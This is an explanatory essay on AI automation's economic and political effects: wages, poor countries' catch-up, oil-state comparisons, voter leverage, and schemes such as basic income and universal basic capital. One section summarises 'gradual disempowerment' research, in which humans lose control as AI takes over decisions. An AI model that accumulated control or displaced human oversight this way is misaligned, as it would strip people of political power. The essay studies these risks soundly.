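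Scott Alexander adds several possibilities in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier essay with a similar conclusion. For example, very rich people might divide their fortunes among a huge number of children, or voters might refuse to let "immortal unemployed plutocrats" rule over them forever. Alexander considers government intervention "pretty likely".

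Trammell and Patel state some of these conditions, including stability and the absence of redistribution. Their argument is about what would happen if the conditions held, so showing that one might fail does not refute it. It does make their prediction for the distant future much less likely, because every condition has to hold for a long time. But people who live on wages would benefit from only some of the failures. If AI systems or a dictator took the capital, workers would be no better off than if billionaires kept it. Workers would gain if governments shared the income with them, but this section assumes no new policies.

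### Why poor countries catch up today

Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in a way that also depends on labor. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Poor countries can grow by importing existing machines and methods and putting underused workers to work with them, while rich countries have to invent new technology.

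Suppose a sewing machine with one operator produces clothes worth $4,000 a month after subtracting the cost of materials and transport. The owner keeps $1,000 in a country where operators earn $3,000 a month, and $3,700 in a poorer country where they earn $300. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build factories in the poorer country, and wages there rise as more companies arrive and compete for workers.

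If the machine needs no operator, the owner keeps $4,000 in either place. Cheap labor no longer attracts the factory, and the company may prefer to build near its customers, engineers or a reliable power supply. Trammell and Patel expect that in a fully automated world, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A country with a twentieth of a richer country's capital per person would continue to have about a twentieth of its income per person. It might grow very fast, but it would no longer catch up.

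Natural resources could help some countries. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workers. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The damage could begin long before full automation. Much of the work that poor countries sell abroad is fairly standardized, such as sewing shirts or answering customers' calls. Suppose a call center in Manila charges an American company $100 for a batch of calls. If software does the same work for $20, the American company saves $80, while the Philippines loses $100 in exports, $70 of which went to the call center's staff. The world gains overall, but none of the gain automatically goes to Manila. Imas is optimistic about human services in rich countries, but warns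 that there is less reason for optimism in poor ones, because they have less income to spend on such services.

### Who would own the AI that poor countries use?

Poor countries could also gain a great deal as customers for AI. A village clinic without a doctor might get good medical advice for a few cents. Many Nigerians started banking by phone without ever having used a branch, and Imas thinks AI could let poor countries skip steps in a similar way.

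The size of that gain depends on how much AI companies can charge. In the debate, Imas compared electricity with social media. Electricity companies supply nearly everybody, but most of the benefit goes to the people and businesses that use the power. Social media platforms took much more of the money. If a few foreign companies controlled the only good AI, they could charge Nigerian hospitals and factories close to what the service was worth. Competition between several companies with equally good models would push the price down toward the cost of running them.

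Open-weight models make the second outcome more likely, because a Nigerian company could download a fairly recent one instead of depending on a single supplier. The company would still have to pay for chips and electricity, and in Restrepo's economic model most of the income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. A free AI model would therefore help Nigerians as users without giving the country much of the income from AI.

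To receive that income, a country needs to own part of the companies that earn it. Trammell would put buying such shares ahead of retraining, without abandoning retraining, and notes that privately held firms still make up well under 20% of the value of larger American companies. If returns were as high as full automation implies, even small holdings could matter. At 20% a year, $100 invested for each citizen would grow to about $3,800 in 20 years, compared with about $265 at 5%. But $100 per person is a large sum for a government that struggles to pay its teachers, and a broad index of public companies might miss the privately held firms that gain the most.

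Economists have studied AI's effects on developing countries much less than its effects on rich ones. Imas called middle-income developing countries the most neglected subject in the economics of AI. This gap is serious because a worker who loses a job in Ohio can at least ask for help from the government that taxes the AI companies, while a worker in Manila has no vote in the country where those companies are based.

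## Would people who lose economic importance also lose political power?

A government may have less reason to help people who lose their jobs once it no longer needs their work. Several writers fear that ordinary people would lose political power along with their economic importance, even in democracies. Some historical evidence supports this fear, but most of it is about how people gained power, and it may be easier to keep the right to vote than to win it.

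### Why governments listen

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.
2. This need gives people leverage, because they can strike, refuse to pay or refuse to fight.
3. AI and robots could do the work, produce the tax revenue and do the fighting.
4. A government could then ignore its people at little cost to itself.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that governments' dependence on people protects them even more than elections do, and that its importance is easy to miss because no country has ever been without it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. With autonomous weapons, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate,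 and AI surveillance could identify the organizers of a protest before it began.

The third step requires AI that can do physical work as well as office work. As long as a country needs people to repair power lines and drive trucks, those people can still bring it to a halt by striking. The fourth step follows only if leverage is the main reason governments look after people, and political scientists disagree about whether it is.

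### Three accounts of how it could happen

The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, thinks a replacement for wages, such as a basic income funded by taxes on companies and property, is fairly easy to design but hard to get adopted. The psychologist Steven Pinker observes that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer, which suggests that help would come largely by itself. Sterri replies that workers had to fight for this spending. They could stop production by striking, full employment made them hard to replace, and political elites feared more revolutions after the Russian Revolution of 1917. A strike at a call center achieves little if software can answer the calls. The *transition paradox* is that replacing workers with AI makes reform more necessary but also harder to win.

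The timing would be even worse if wages rose before they collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Workers would have the most bargaining power shortly before they lost it, when they were doing too well to feel much need for a new welfare system.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what governments and companies would gain from looking after people. If a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and the child later pays $150,000 more in taxes, the government gains $50,000. If nearly all tax revenue came from AI companies, the government would get almost nothing back for the same spending. Drago and Laine compare this with the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad governments.

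Drago and Laine expect the *intelligence curse* to be stronger than the resource curse in oil states. Oil eventually runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people for its army and ministries. A country that got its income from AI might have neither reason to invest in its people. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

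Some people stay in charge in both of these accounts, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a *gradual disempowerment* in which even company owners and ministers could lose control, without any person or AI trying to seize it. For example, a firm lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because this is faster. Rivals that don't do the same fall behind. After enough such decisions, elections still take place, but politicians depend on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it.

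Problems in the economy, the state and culture could worsen one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can lobby against limits on doing so, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing policy and public opinion. Cultural beliefs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how badly it harmed its human followers.

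If the government replaced the wages that people had lost to AI, they would have an income again, but they would depend for it on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

The accounts also differ in what they recommend. Sterri, like Drago and Laine, wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, which would preserve workers' leverage for as long as AI still needed their help. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for keeping people from losing power. Making every AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because the firm and the ministry in the example got exactly what they asked for.

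### Why elites gave people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had little reason to trust that the payments would continue. Revolution was possible only in certain years, such as during a slump, and the rich could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote let the poor set taxes themselves even when revolution was no longer a threat.

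Suppose a poor person has an income of 10 a year, or 16 with the highest workable taxes on the rich, and expects 14 a year after a revolution. Each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. If the rich pay only in years when a revolution is possible, their offer is worth as much as a steady income of

16 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 6

where q is the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year. At q = 0.1, the offer is worth 11.1, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 16. At q = 0.8, it is worth 14.9, and they accept it. People who can threaten a revolution most of the time may therefore get welfare without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the 19th century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

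If AI made revolution impossible, the rich in this model would have no reason to offer either money or votes. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voting rights can't be taken back once granted. They admit that coups happen, but think it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed. Their model therefore explains how people got the vote but doesn't address whether they would keep it if AI removed the threat of revolution.

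There is good evidence that fear of revolution played a part in extending the vote. When Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, assuming that a revolution in one country alarmed the governments of its neighbors. Each additional revolutionary event was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men in neighboring countries who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform.

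Peaceful pressure mattered too. Aidt and Franck found that violence affected the British election of 1831, but that members of Parliament then responded to demonstrations, meetings and petitions when they voted on the reform.

Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led to voting reform, which would fit governments' need for soldiers. The connection between who fights and who holds power may be very old. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford to fight with it, and this elite held most of the power. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

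Other theories explain why elites would share the vote even without a threat. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* that much of the elite supported extending the vote so that politicians would stop handing out favors and compete by offering programs that benefited everyone. That motive could survive the arrival of AI, since rich people would still suffer from corrupt government. In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh argue that elites share the vote when they cannot pay for a valuable public project by themselves. They would no longer have this reason to share it if AI gave the government plenty of money.

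In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) doubts that most rulers chose democracy. Treisman examined every democratization between 1800 and 2015. Depending on how democratization is defined, 22–39% fit at least one theory in which rulers share power deliberately, while rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 67–85%. For example, Chile's Augusto Pinochet overestimated his government's popularity and lost a vote, and Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri started a war and lost it. These classifications rest on Treisman's own reading of the history, but the gap between the two ranges is large.

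If Treisman is right, people have often gained power without the elite deciding that it needed them, but that is not very reassuring about AI. Pinochet's and Galtieri's mistakes mattered because voters, rivals and disloyal colleagues could take advantage of them. AI could help a ruler avoid such mistakes, for example by predicting how people would vote, and it could replace some of the people who might otherwise switch sides.

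### What oil does to democracy

Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on income that most of the population does little to produce. These governments differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

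Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats in oil states tend to share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, so Oman's generosity may have depended on such a threat. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work with AI, because a government with good enough surveillance could spot nearly every threat early. A ruler who shares money out of fear can also stop once the danger has passed, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

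Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general. Many studies had found that countries with more oil are less democratic, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) objected that these countries may also differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. For example, a kingdom that had never held an election before it found oil might not have held one even if it had found none. When Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, they found no sign that depending on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

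Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but they found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980 on. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the oil profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of it.

If this explanation is right, it creates a problem for anyone who wants to share the gains from AI. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone a basic income would resemble the oil states of the 1980s, since it would control most of the country's income and need little from its people. Letting the companies keep their profits would avoid this, but the government would then have little to share, and the companies might become more powerful than it.

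*Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) reports growing agreement that oil-rich autocrats easily suppress most pressure for political change but often struggle with violent challenges. AI-controlled weapons could make violent challenges easier to suppress too.

Established democracies seem to cope much better with oil wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively high levels of democracy did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway is only a partial test, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians could still stop the country from functioning by staying home from work.

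### Why people might keep their power

Rich countries already support many people who do little or no paid work, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that no law of nature prevents such support from continuing indefinitely. It can even sustain itself, because each rich person pays taxes to avoid being punished by courts that the other rich people's taxes fund.

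Pensioners are weak evidence for this view. Most of them used to work, they can vote, and nearly every worker expects to become one. People with severe disabilities are a better test, because many of them have never had much economic leverage and still get help. But they live in countries where most voters work, have disabled friends or relatives, and could become disabled themselves. The help they get shows that a society will look after a minority it does not need economically. Looking after a majority would cost far more, although AI might make the country rich enough to afford it. Trammell and Ho themselves understand why people might want a stronger guarantee, such as owning some of the machines.

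People without jobs would also still have votes, and they would become a larger part of the electorate as AI replaced more workers. If 60% of voters had lost their wages, a party that promised a basic income could win easily. But Sterri cautions that unemployed people might blame immigrants or foreign powers instead of agreeing on a demand, and that if voting were the only power they had left, they might be unable to stop someone from taking it away.

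A government that wanted to cancel an election would still need officials to close the polling stations, judges to approve the decision and police officers to clear the streets. This need for cooperation could protect democracy long after most citizens had lost their economic importance, but only while people held those jobs. A country in which AI did nearly all the office work in private companies would be much safer than one that had also automated its courts, police and army. Autocracies have fewer such protections, and Drago and Laine expect them to succumb to the intelligence curse.

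AI could also help citizens organize. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use it to read a 900-page housing bill, draft objections and find other people with the same complaint. People without jobs would also have more time for politics. Drago and Laine hope for tools like these but do not expect them to be ready before AI starts replacing workers on a large scale. The government would also have AI, and its AI would probably be better. Even a well-organized group needs something to bargain with, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have hardly any money to spend.

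People who could no longer affect decisions would have no way to object if the payments they lived on stopped. Some might still not mind losing power if AI made them rich, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live comfortably for a long time while their influence shrank.

### How a short lead could become a large one

Countries can also lose leverage over one another. A rich country that buys its clothes from Bangladesh has some reason to care whether Bangladesh is stable, but this reason weakens once machines at home can make the clothes. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes a risk that most nations will rely on foreign AI while having little influence over how it develops. Drago and Laine expect even generous countries to pay a basic income only to their own citizens, so people's standard of living could depend even more on where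 they were born.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and describes policies meant to secure American dominance. How far a leader could pull away depends on how fast economies grow. Coefficient Giving compares this to a bicycle race in which a rider with a 30-second lead gets farther ahead in distance on a downhill stretch, even though the lead is still 30 seconds.

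Suppose two equally large countries follow the same path, but one starts later. The table shows how large the leader's economy would be as a multiple of the other's.

| Growth per year | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 18% | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 900% | 3.2 | 100 |

A two-year lead hardly matters at today's growth rates. If growth reached 18% a year, as it does after AGI in Korinek and Suh's simulated economy, the same lead would make the leader's economy 39% larger. That is a big advantage, but it would not let one country rule the others.

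Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines a more extreme case, in which growth keeps accelerating. The leader could then end up with more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone, though Forethought thinks this would happen only if the leader tried hard to achieve it. Under the table's simple assumptions, a country starting with a quarter of the world's output would need a lead of about eight years if economies doubled every year, or two and a half years if they grew tenfold every year, and both rates are far faster than any economy has ever grown.

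A leading country would also have to keep its technology from spreading. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant argued that this would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that spies and employees leak information at human speed, which would be too slow to help others keep up with a country progressing a hundred times faster than normal.

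So far, AI has spread quickly, and open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. No country leads in everything. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. China also received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, although the number of patents is a poor measure of their importance.

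### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that countries agree in advance to share what they gain from AI. Agreeing early helps because nobody knows yet who will be ahead. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the gains, leaving 10% for the other. Both might sign a treaty that guaranteed the loser 30%, because each would still expect 50% on average and would have less to fear from losing. Such a treaty might also make them less desperate to win the race. Once one country was clearly ahead, signing would only reduce its share from 90% to 70%.

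The essay *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* likewise concludes that countries and other parties have to make such deals early or never. It also warns that governments could commit to enormously important terms before they understood what they were giving away, and that a bad deal might be impossible to correct later.

A sharing treaty would have the same weakness as the promises of the 19th-century rich, because the winner would have to pay when the loser could no longer force it to. Despite several international agreements, poorer countries that provide genetic material for medical research usually do not get the benefits of the resulting products, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*. A treaty would be more credible if countries exchanged something valuable when they signed it, such as shares in each other's AI companies, although a country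 that became powerful enough could still confiscate the shares.

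## What would a society that works for everyone have to provide?

If AI took over most paid work, a society that works for everyone would have to provide people with an income that doesn't depend on a job, some way to stop others from taking that income away, and something to do that they and their neighbors respect. "Benefiting everyone" is too vague a goal to check, since paying every citizen $10 a year would achieve it. The table turns it into six requirements, each with a test.

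| Requirement | What would count as meeting it |
| --- | --- |
| Secure income | Nobody goes without food, housing, medical care or a normal social life for lack of a wage, and payments keep up with prices. |
| Share in ownership | When profits from AI rise, the poorer half's income grows by at least the same percentage as the average, through assets or legal claims that an ordinary budget vote cannot cancel. |
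| Political voice | Citizens can remove a government that cuts their support, even if nobody needs their work. |
| Purpose and standing | People without jobs are about as healthy and as satisfied with life as workers with the same income. |
| Protection during the transition | Help arrives within weeks of a lost income, includes people who never found a first job, and lasts until they have another income. |
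| Inclusion of other countries | The poorest countries keep growing at least as fast as the richest, even if they own no AI companies. |

Rich countries already fail some of these tests. In a December 2025 poll of 6,265 Americans, included in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), only 53% said they could usually pay basic bills without worrying too much. Just 25% were confident about their financial future, although unemployment was below 5%. The United States would probably fail the ownership test too, because the poorer half of households own so few shares.

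Political voice is the hardest of these provisions to test in advance. Even decades of fair elections don't show what would happen if a government stopped needing its people. Better signs are whether governments leave office when they lose elections, and whether the courts, police and election offices still employ enough people who could refuse an illegal order.

### Enough for everyone, or smaller gaps?

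People who accept all six requirements can still disagree about how large the gap between rich and poor may be. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that the moral aim is for everyone to have enough, and that once they do, it doesn't matter if some have much more. Suppose everyone in one country has an income of $50,000, while in another most people have $100,000 and a few thousand have $100 million. If $50,000 is enough, Frankfurt would object to neither country, and everyone would be richer in the unequal one.

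Egalitarians object that such a gap is unfair in itself, especially if the fortunes come from shares that the owners' grandparents happened to buy before AGI. Critics usually reply that burning the fortunes would close the gap without helping anyone. Most egalitarians agree that this would be foolish, because they don't care only about equality, but they would still want to share the money out.

Large gaps between rich and poor can also be dangerous, whether or not they are unfair. Someone who makes $100 million a year can spend as much on political campaigns as the combined income of 1,000 people who each make $100,000, and might use the money to abolish the taxes that pay for everyone else's income. People who, like Frankfurt, care only that everyone has enough can accept enormous differences in houses and yachts, but not in influence over courts, elections and the press, because a few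 people could then stop others from having enough. A country could limit political spending instead of wealth, but the limits would have to survive lobbying by the people they restrict.

The reason for sharing also affects how much to share. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries why others should benefit from AI wealth. The most common answer, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% thought companies owed people money for training AI on their data. Compensation can stop once people are as well off as they were before, which fits the idea that what matters is having enough. If people are owed a share because AI is built on common knowledge, that limit doesn't apply, and people whose jobs AI never affected have a claim too.

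### Cheap does not mean provided

If AI makes the world rich enough, a good life for everyone might cost only a tiny share of total income. Suppose a comfortable life costs $40,000 a year in a country where the average income is $90,000. Providing it for everybody would take 44% of the country's income. If output grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same, it would take 4.4%, and after hundredfold growth, 0.44%. A few generous billionaires could then pay for it even if the government refused. Some people therefore expect poverty to be a minor problem after AGI, as long as humans remain in control.

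The objection is that people often leave problems unsolved even when they would be cheap to solve. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost under $900 billion a year, less than 1% of the world's income, but nobody does it. Growth alone does not remove the obstacles. Wars and corrupt officials make it harder to deliver the money, and voters in rich countries prefer to spend most of it at home.

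Extreme poverty has fallen a great deal since 1990, mostly because people in countries such as China earned more from their work. AGI could remove that way out of poverty. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* argues that distribution becomes a political choice once production no longer depends on labor. Trammell and Ho add that people with little savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves afterward.

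Growth would still help, because voters are more likely to accept a tax that takes 4% of national income than one that takes 44%. Rich countries already support many people who do not work. But somebody has to decide to pay for this support, and homes in good locations may stay expensive.

### Does the harm come from lost income or a lost role?

People who lose a job lose a role as well as an income, and losing the role seems to cause much of the harm. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that when a man lost his job, his satisfaction with life fell much further than the loss of income could explain.

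In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. Retirement made little difference to people who had been working. People don't expect retirees to work, so the finding suggests that much of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from being out of work at an age when others expect you to have a job. If AI took most people's jobs, that expectation might fade, and unemployment might hurt less than it does now.

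Other benefits of a job could be harder to replace. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists status, purpose and daily structure, and finds strong evidence that retirement contributes to cognitive decline. People could therefore be content without work and still lose some mental sharpness. The review also concludes, contrary to a common belief, that social contact is not a separate benefit of work. Unemployed people who withdraw from social life seem to do so mainly because they have less money and lower standing, so a good income would probably prevent some of their isolation.

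Workers say they care about more than pay. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 81% were satisfied with their jobs and that a majority were attached to them for non-monetary reasons. For 17%, the main attraction was recognition and prestige. However, these people have jobs in a society that respects jobs, so their answers do not show how they would feel if few of their friends worked.

About 67% of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents said their work made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27% said their job met their own definition of a good one. Preserving existing jobs could therefore still leave many people without good ones.

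*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* suggests volunteering, guaranteed jobs or much shorter working hours as ways to keep the benefits of work. A retired accountant who coaches a children's football team three evenings a week has a schedule, a purpose and the parents' respect without a wage. But most volunteers today chose to volunteer, and many also have a job or a pension. Coaching might not satisfy a 30-year-old accountant who still wanted to be an accountant.

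### What people say they want

Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, and 64% of respondents were worried about it. When people chose their top three hopes for AI from a list, 48% included curing diseases, the most common choice. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. Anthropic is one of those companies, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust.

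Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among the 3,488 adults surveyed, about half or more in every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control.

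How people want to share the gains is less clear, because their answers about cash seem to contradict one another. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, nearly every group's favorite option was a cash payment from a tax on AI profits. But cash did badly in a Blue Rose poll of 6,594 Americans in March 2026, and it did both very well and very badly in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey.

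| Survey | What people compared with cash | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Rose Research | New, good-paying jobs | 54% jobs, 17% cash |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Guaranteed jobs with shorter hours | 52% jobs, 39% guaranteed income |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Free public services, among other options | 57% services, 10% cash |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Government grants or better public services, paid for by a global AI fund | 67% cash, 9% grants or services |
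| Just Capital | Public ownership stakes, gifts of shares, retraining | Cash first, except among the youngest |

The alternatives to cash explain much of the contradiction. People tend to prefer a good job to cash, but they prefer cash to a promise that a government or a fund will spend the money well. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them, and 56% of its respondents distrusted their own government. Just Capital's youngest respondents preferred ownership stakes and training, perhaps because they have the most time to wait for the benefits.

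The wording matters too, because "good-paying jobs" is an attractive phrase and Blue Rose did not ask what people would want if no such jobs existed. A Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans, reported in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, came closer by describing a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. More people chose equal ownership of the machines by all citizens than any other arrangement, but they still preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests instead of working would be a good thing.

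All of these surveys have limits. Blue Rose used online panels and, in its March presentation, also tested campaign messages for Democrats. Just Capital's article gives no sample size. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited people online, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so its results do not represent the populations of the 64 countries.

American workers also seem to want help with changing jobs. In a Milken–Harris poll described in Fortune (2026), workers supported advance notice of layoffs, free community college training, and wage insurance, which usually pays part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. The pollsters' summary was that workers do not want "a check to sit it out".

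People who use AI a lot are more hopeful, but they too want to keep some kind of work. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The largest group, 19%, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work, and about a third of all users wanted more time, money or peace of mind. The interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive. In a separate survey, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 users what economy they hoped for in ten years. Over half wanted meaningful work alongside AI, just over half wanted AI to do the tedious parts, and about a third wanted the gains to be widely shared. Only 12% of respondents in the second survey were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

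People in poorer countries expect much more from AI. UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2025) surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. IISD reported that six in ten expected AI to affect their employment positively, and only 13% thought it could cause job losses. About a fifth had recently used AI for work, health or education, according to Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, but two-thirds expected to do so within a year. In *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?*, Conceição (2025) argues that meeting these expectations is urgent because job opportunities are disappearing across lower-income countries. People there may hope more for useful tools than for a share of foreign profits, but the inclusion test also requires their incomes to keep up.

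### When the requirements conflict

Generous cash support can leave people with very little control. If a country taxed its AI companies and paid every adult $60,000 a year, everyone would easily have enough income. But if that payment were nearly all they had, the ministry that sent it could silence a critic by delaying it for two months. A larger payment would make this worse, because people would have more to lose by offending the government.

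Giving people shares instead would make them less dependent on the ministry, but it could make their income less secure. Suppose everyone gets $100,000 in company shares. A family with medical debts might sell its shares to a rich investor in the first year and have nothing left when wages collapse, while the investor collects the dividends. A ban on selling would prevent this, but then the family couldn't use its own property in an emergency.

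Many people would like to keep politicians away from the money. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked who should run a global AI fund, 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund had reached global scale. Only 34% thought its members should be chosen mainly by election, while 48% preferred to choose them for their expertise. Such a council might protect the fund from a corrupt president, but voters would find it harder to remove if it made bad decisions, which is a serious drawback if the vote is the main power people have left.

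Equal shares can conflict with helping the poorest. A global fund with $100 billion a year could give everyone in the world about $12, or the poorest 800 million people $125 each. Most of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents would start where people are poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Equal ownership by all citizens, the most popular choice in Ramamurti's poll of Americans, would leave out nearly all of those 800 million people.

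Protecting workers in one country can also hurt workers in another. If the United States required companies to answer customers' calls with American staff, the rule would save some jobs in Ohio from software and foreign competition. Call-center workers in Manila would lose their jobs sooner and would have no claim on the American programs meant to help people through the transition.

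## Which ways of sharing the gains could do it?

Cash payments could replace lost wages within months, but they would not change who owns the machines. Giving people a stake in the machines would protect their income better, but a large enough stake would take decades to build unless a government took shares from current owners. A country that wanted to meet most of the six requirements would probably need both, along with taxes that still raise money after wages shrink.

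### From cash to ownership

Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control over capital they give ordinary people, from least to most.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash, paid from taxes | The owners, though voters can elect a government that taxes and regulates them |
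| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services, paid from the fund's returns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Shares of their own, with dividends | Citizens, as shareholders |
| UBC with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can stop some of the machines | Citizens, directly |

If a company that runs robot warehouses moves from Ohio to Singapore, a basic income that depends on American corporate taxes may shrink. A sovereign wealth fund that owns 10% of the company would still get 10% of the dividends, as would citizens who owned those shares themselves. In a political crisis, a new government could stop the fund's payments with one decision, but to stop the citizens' dividends it would have to confiscate shares from millions of people.

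The kill switch is a thought experiment in which citizens can switch off some of the robots, which gives them a threat like the one workers now have in the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this "might sound cartoonish" and that a badly designed version would be immensely dangerous. A hacker who got hold of the switches could shut down a city's water supply.

Spreading ownership among more people does not always give them more influence over companies. Someone with ten of a company's billion shares has little reason to vote at the annual meeting, whereas a fund with 10% of the shares can help replace the chief executive. A democratic country with an active fund might therefore control its companies better than a country with millions of small shareholders.

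Universal basic services, such as free housing, food and transport, differ from cash mainly in how much choice people get. A family in free public housing is safe from rising rents, but the government decides where it lives. A wealth fund can pay for either cash or services. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might buy shares for them. People used to living on wages may save too little. Spreading ownership widely may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, including people who would rather have spent the money. And a large fund can buy into private companies that don't accept small investors, which matters if those companies earn the highest returns.

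### Taxes for an economy with less work

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages in which governments could no longer rely on taxing wages. In the first, human labor loses most of its value, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of that output for their own purposes, such as building more AI systems.

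For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, like the value-added tax most countries already have. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. In both cases, somebody with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax. Unlike a wage tax, a consumption tax therefore reaches people who live on their fortunes.

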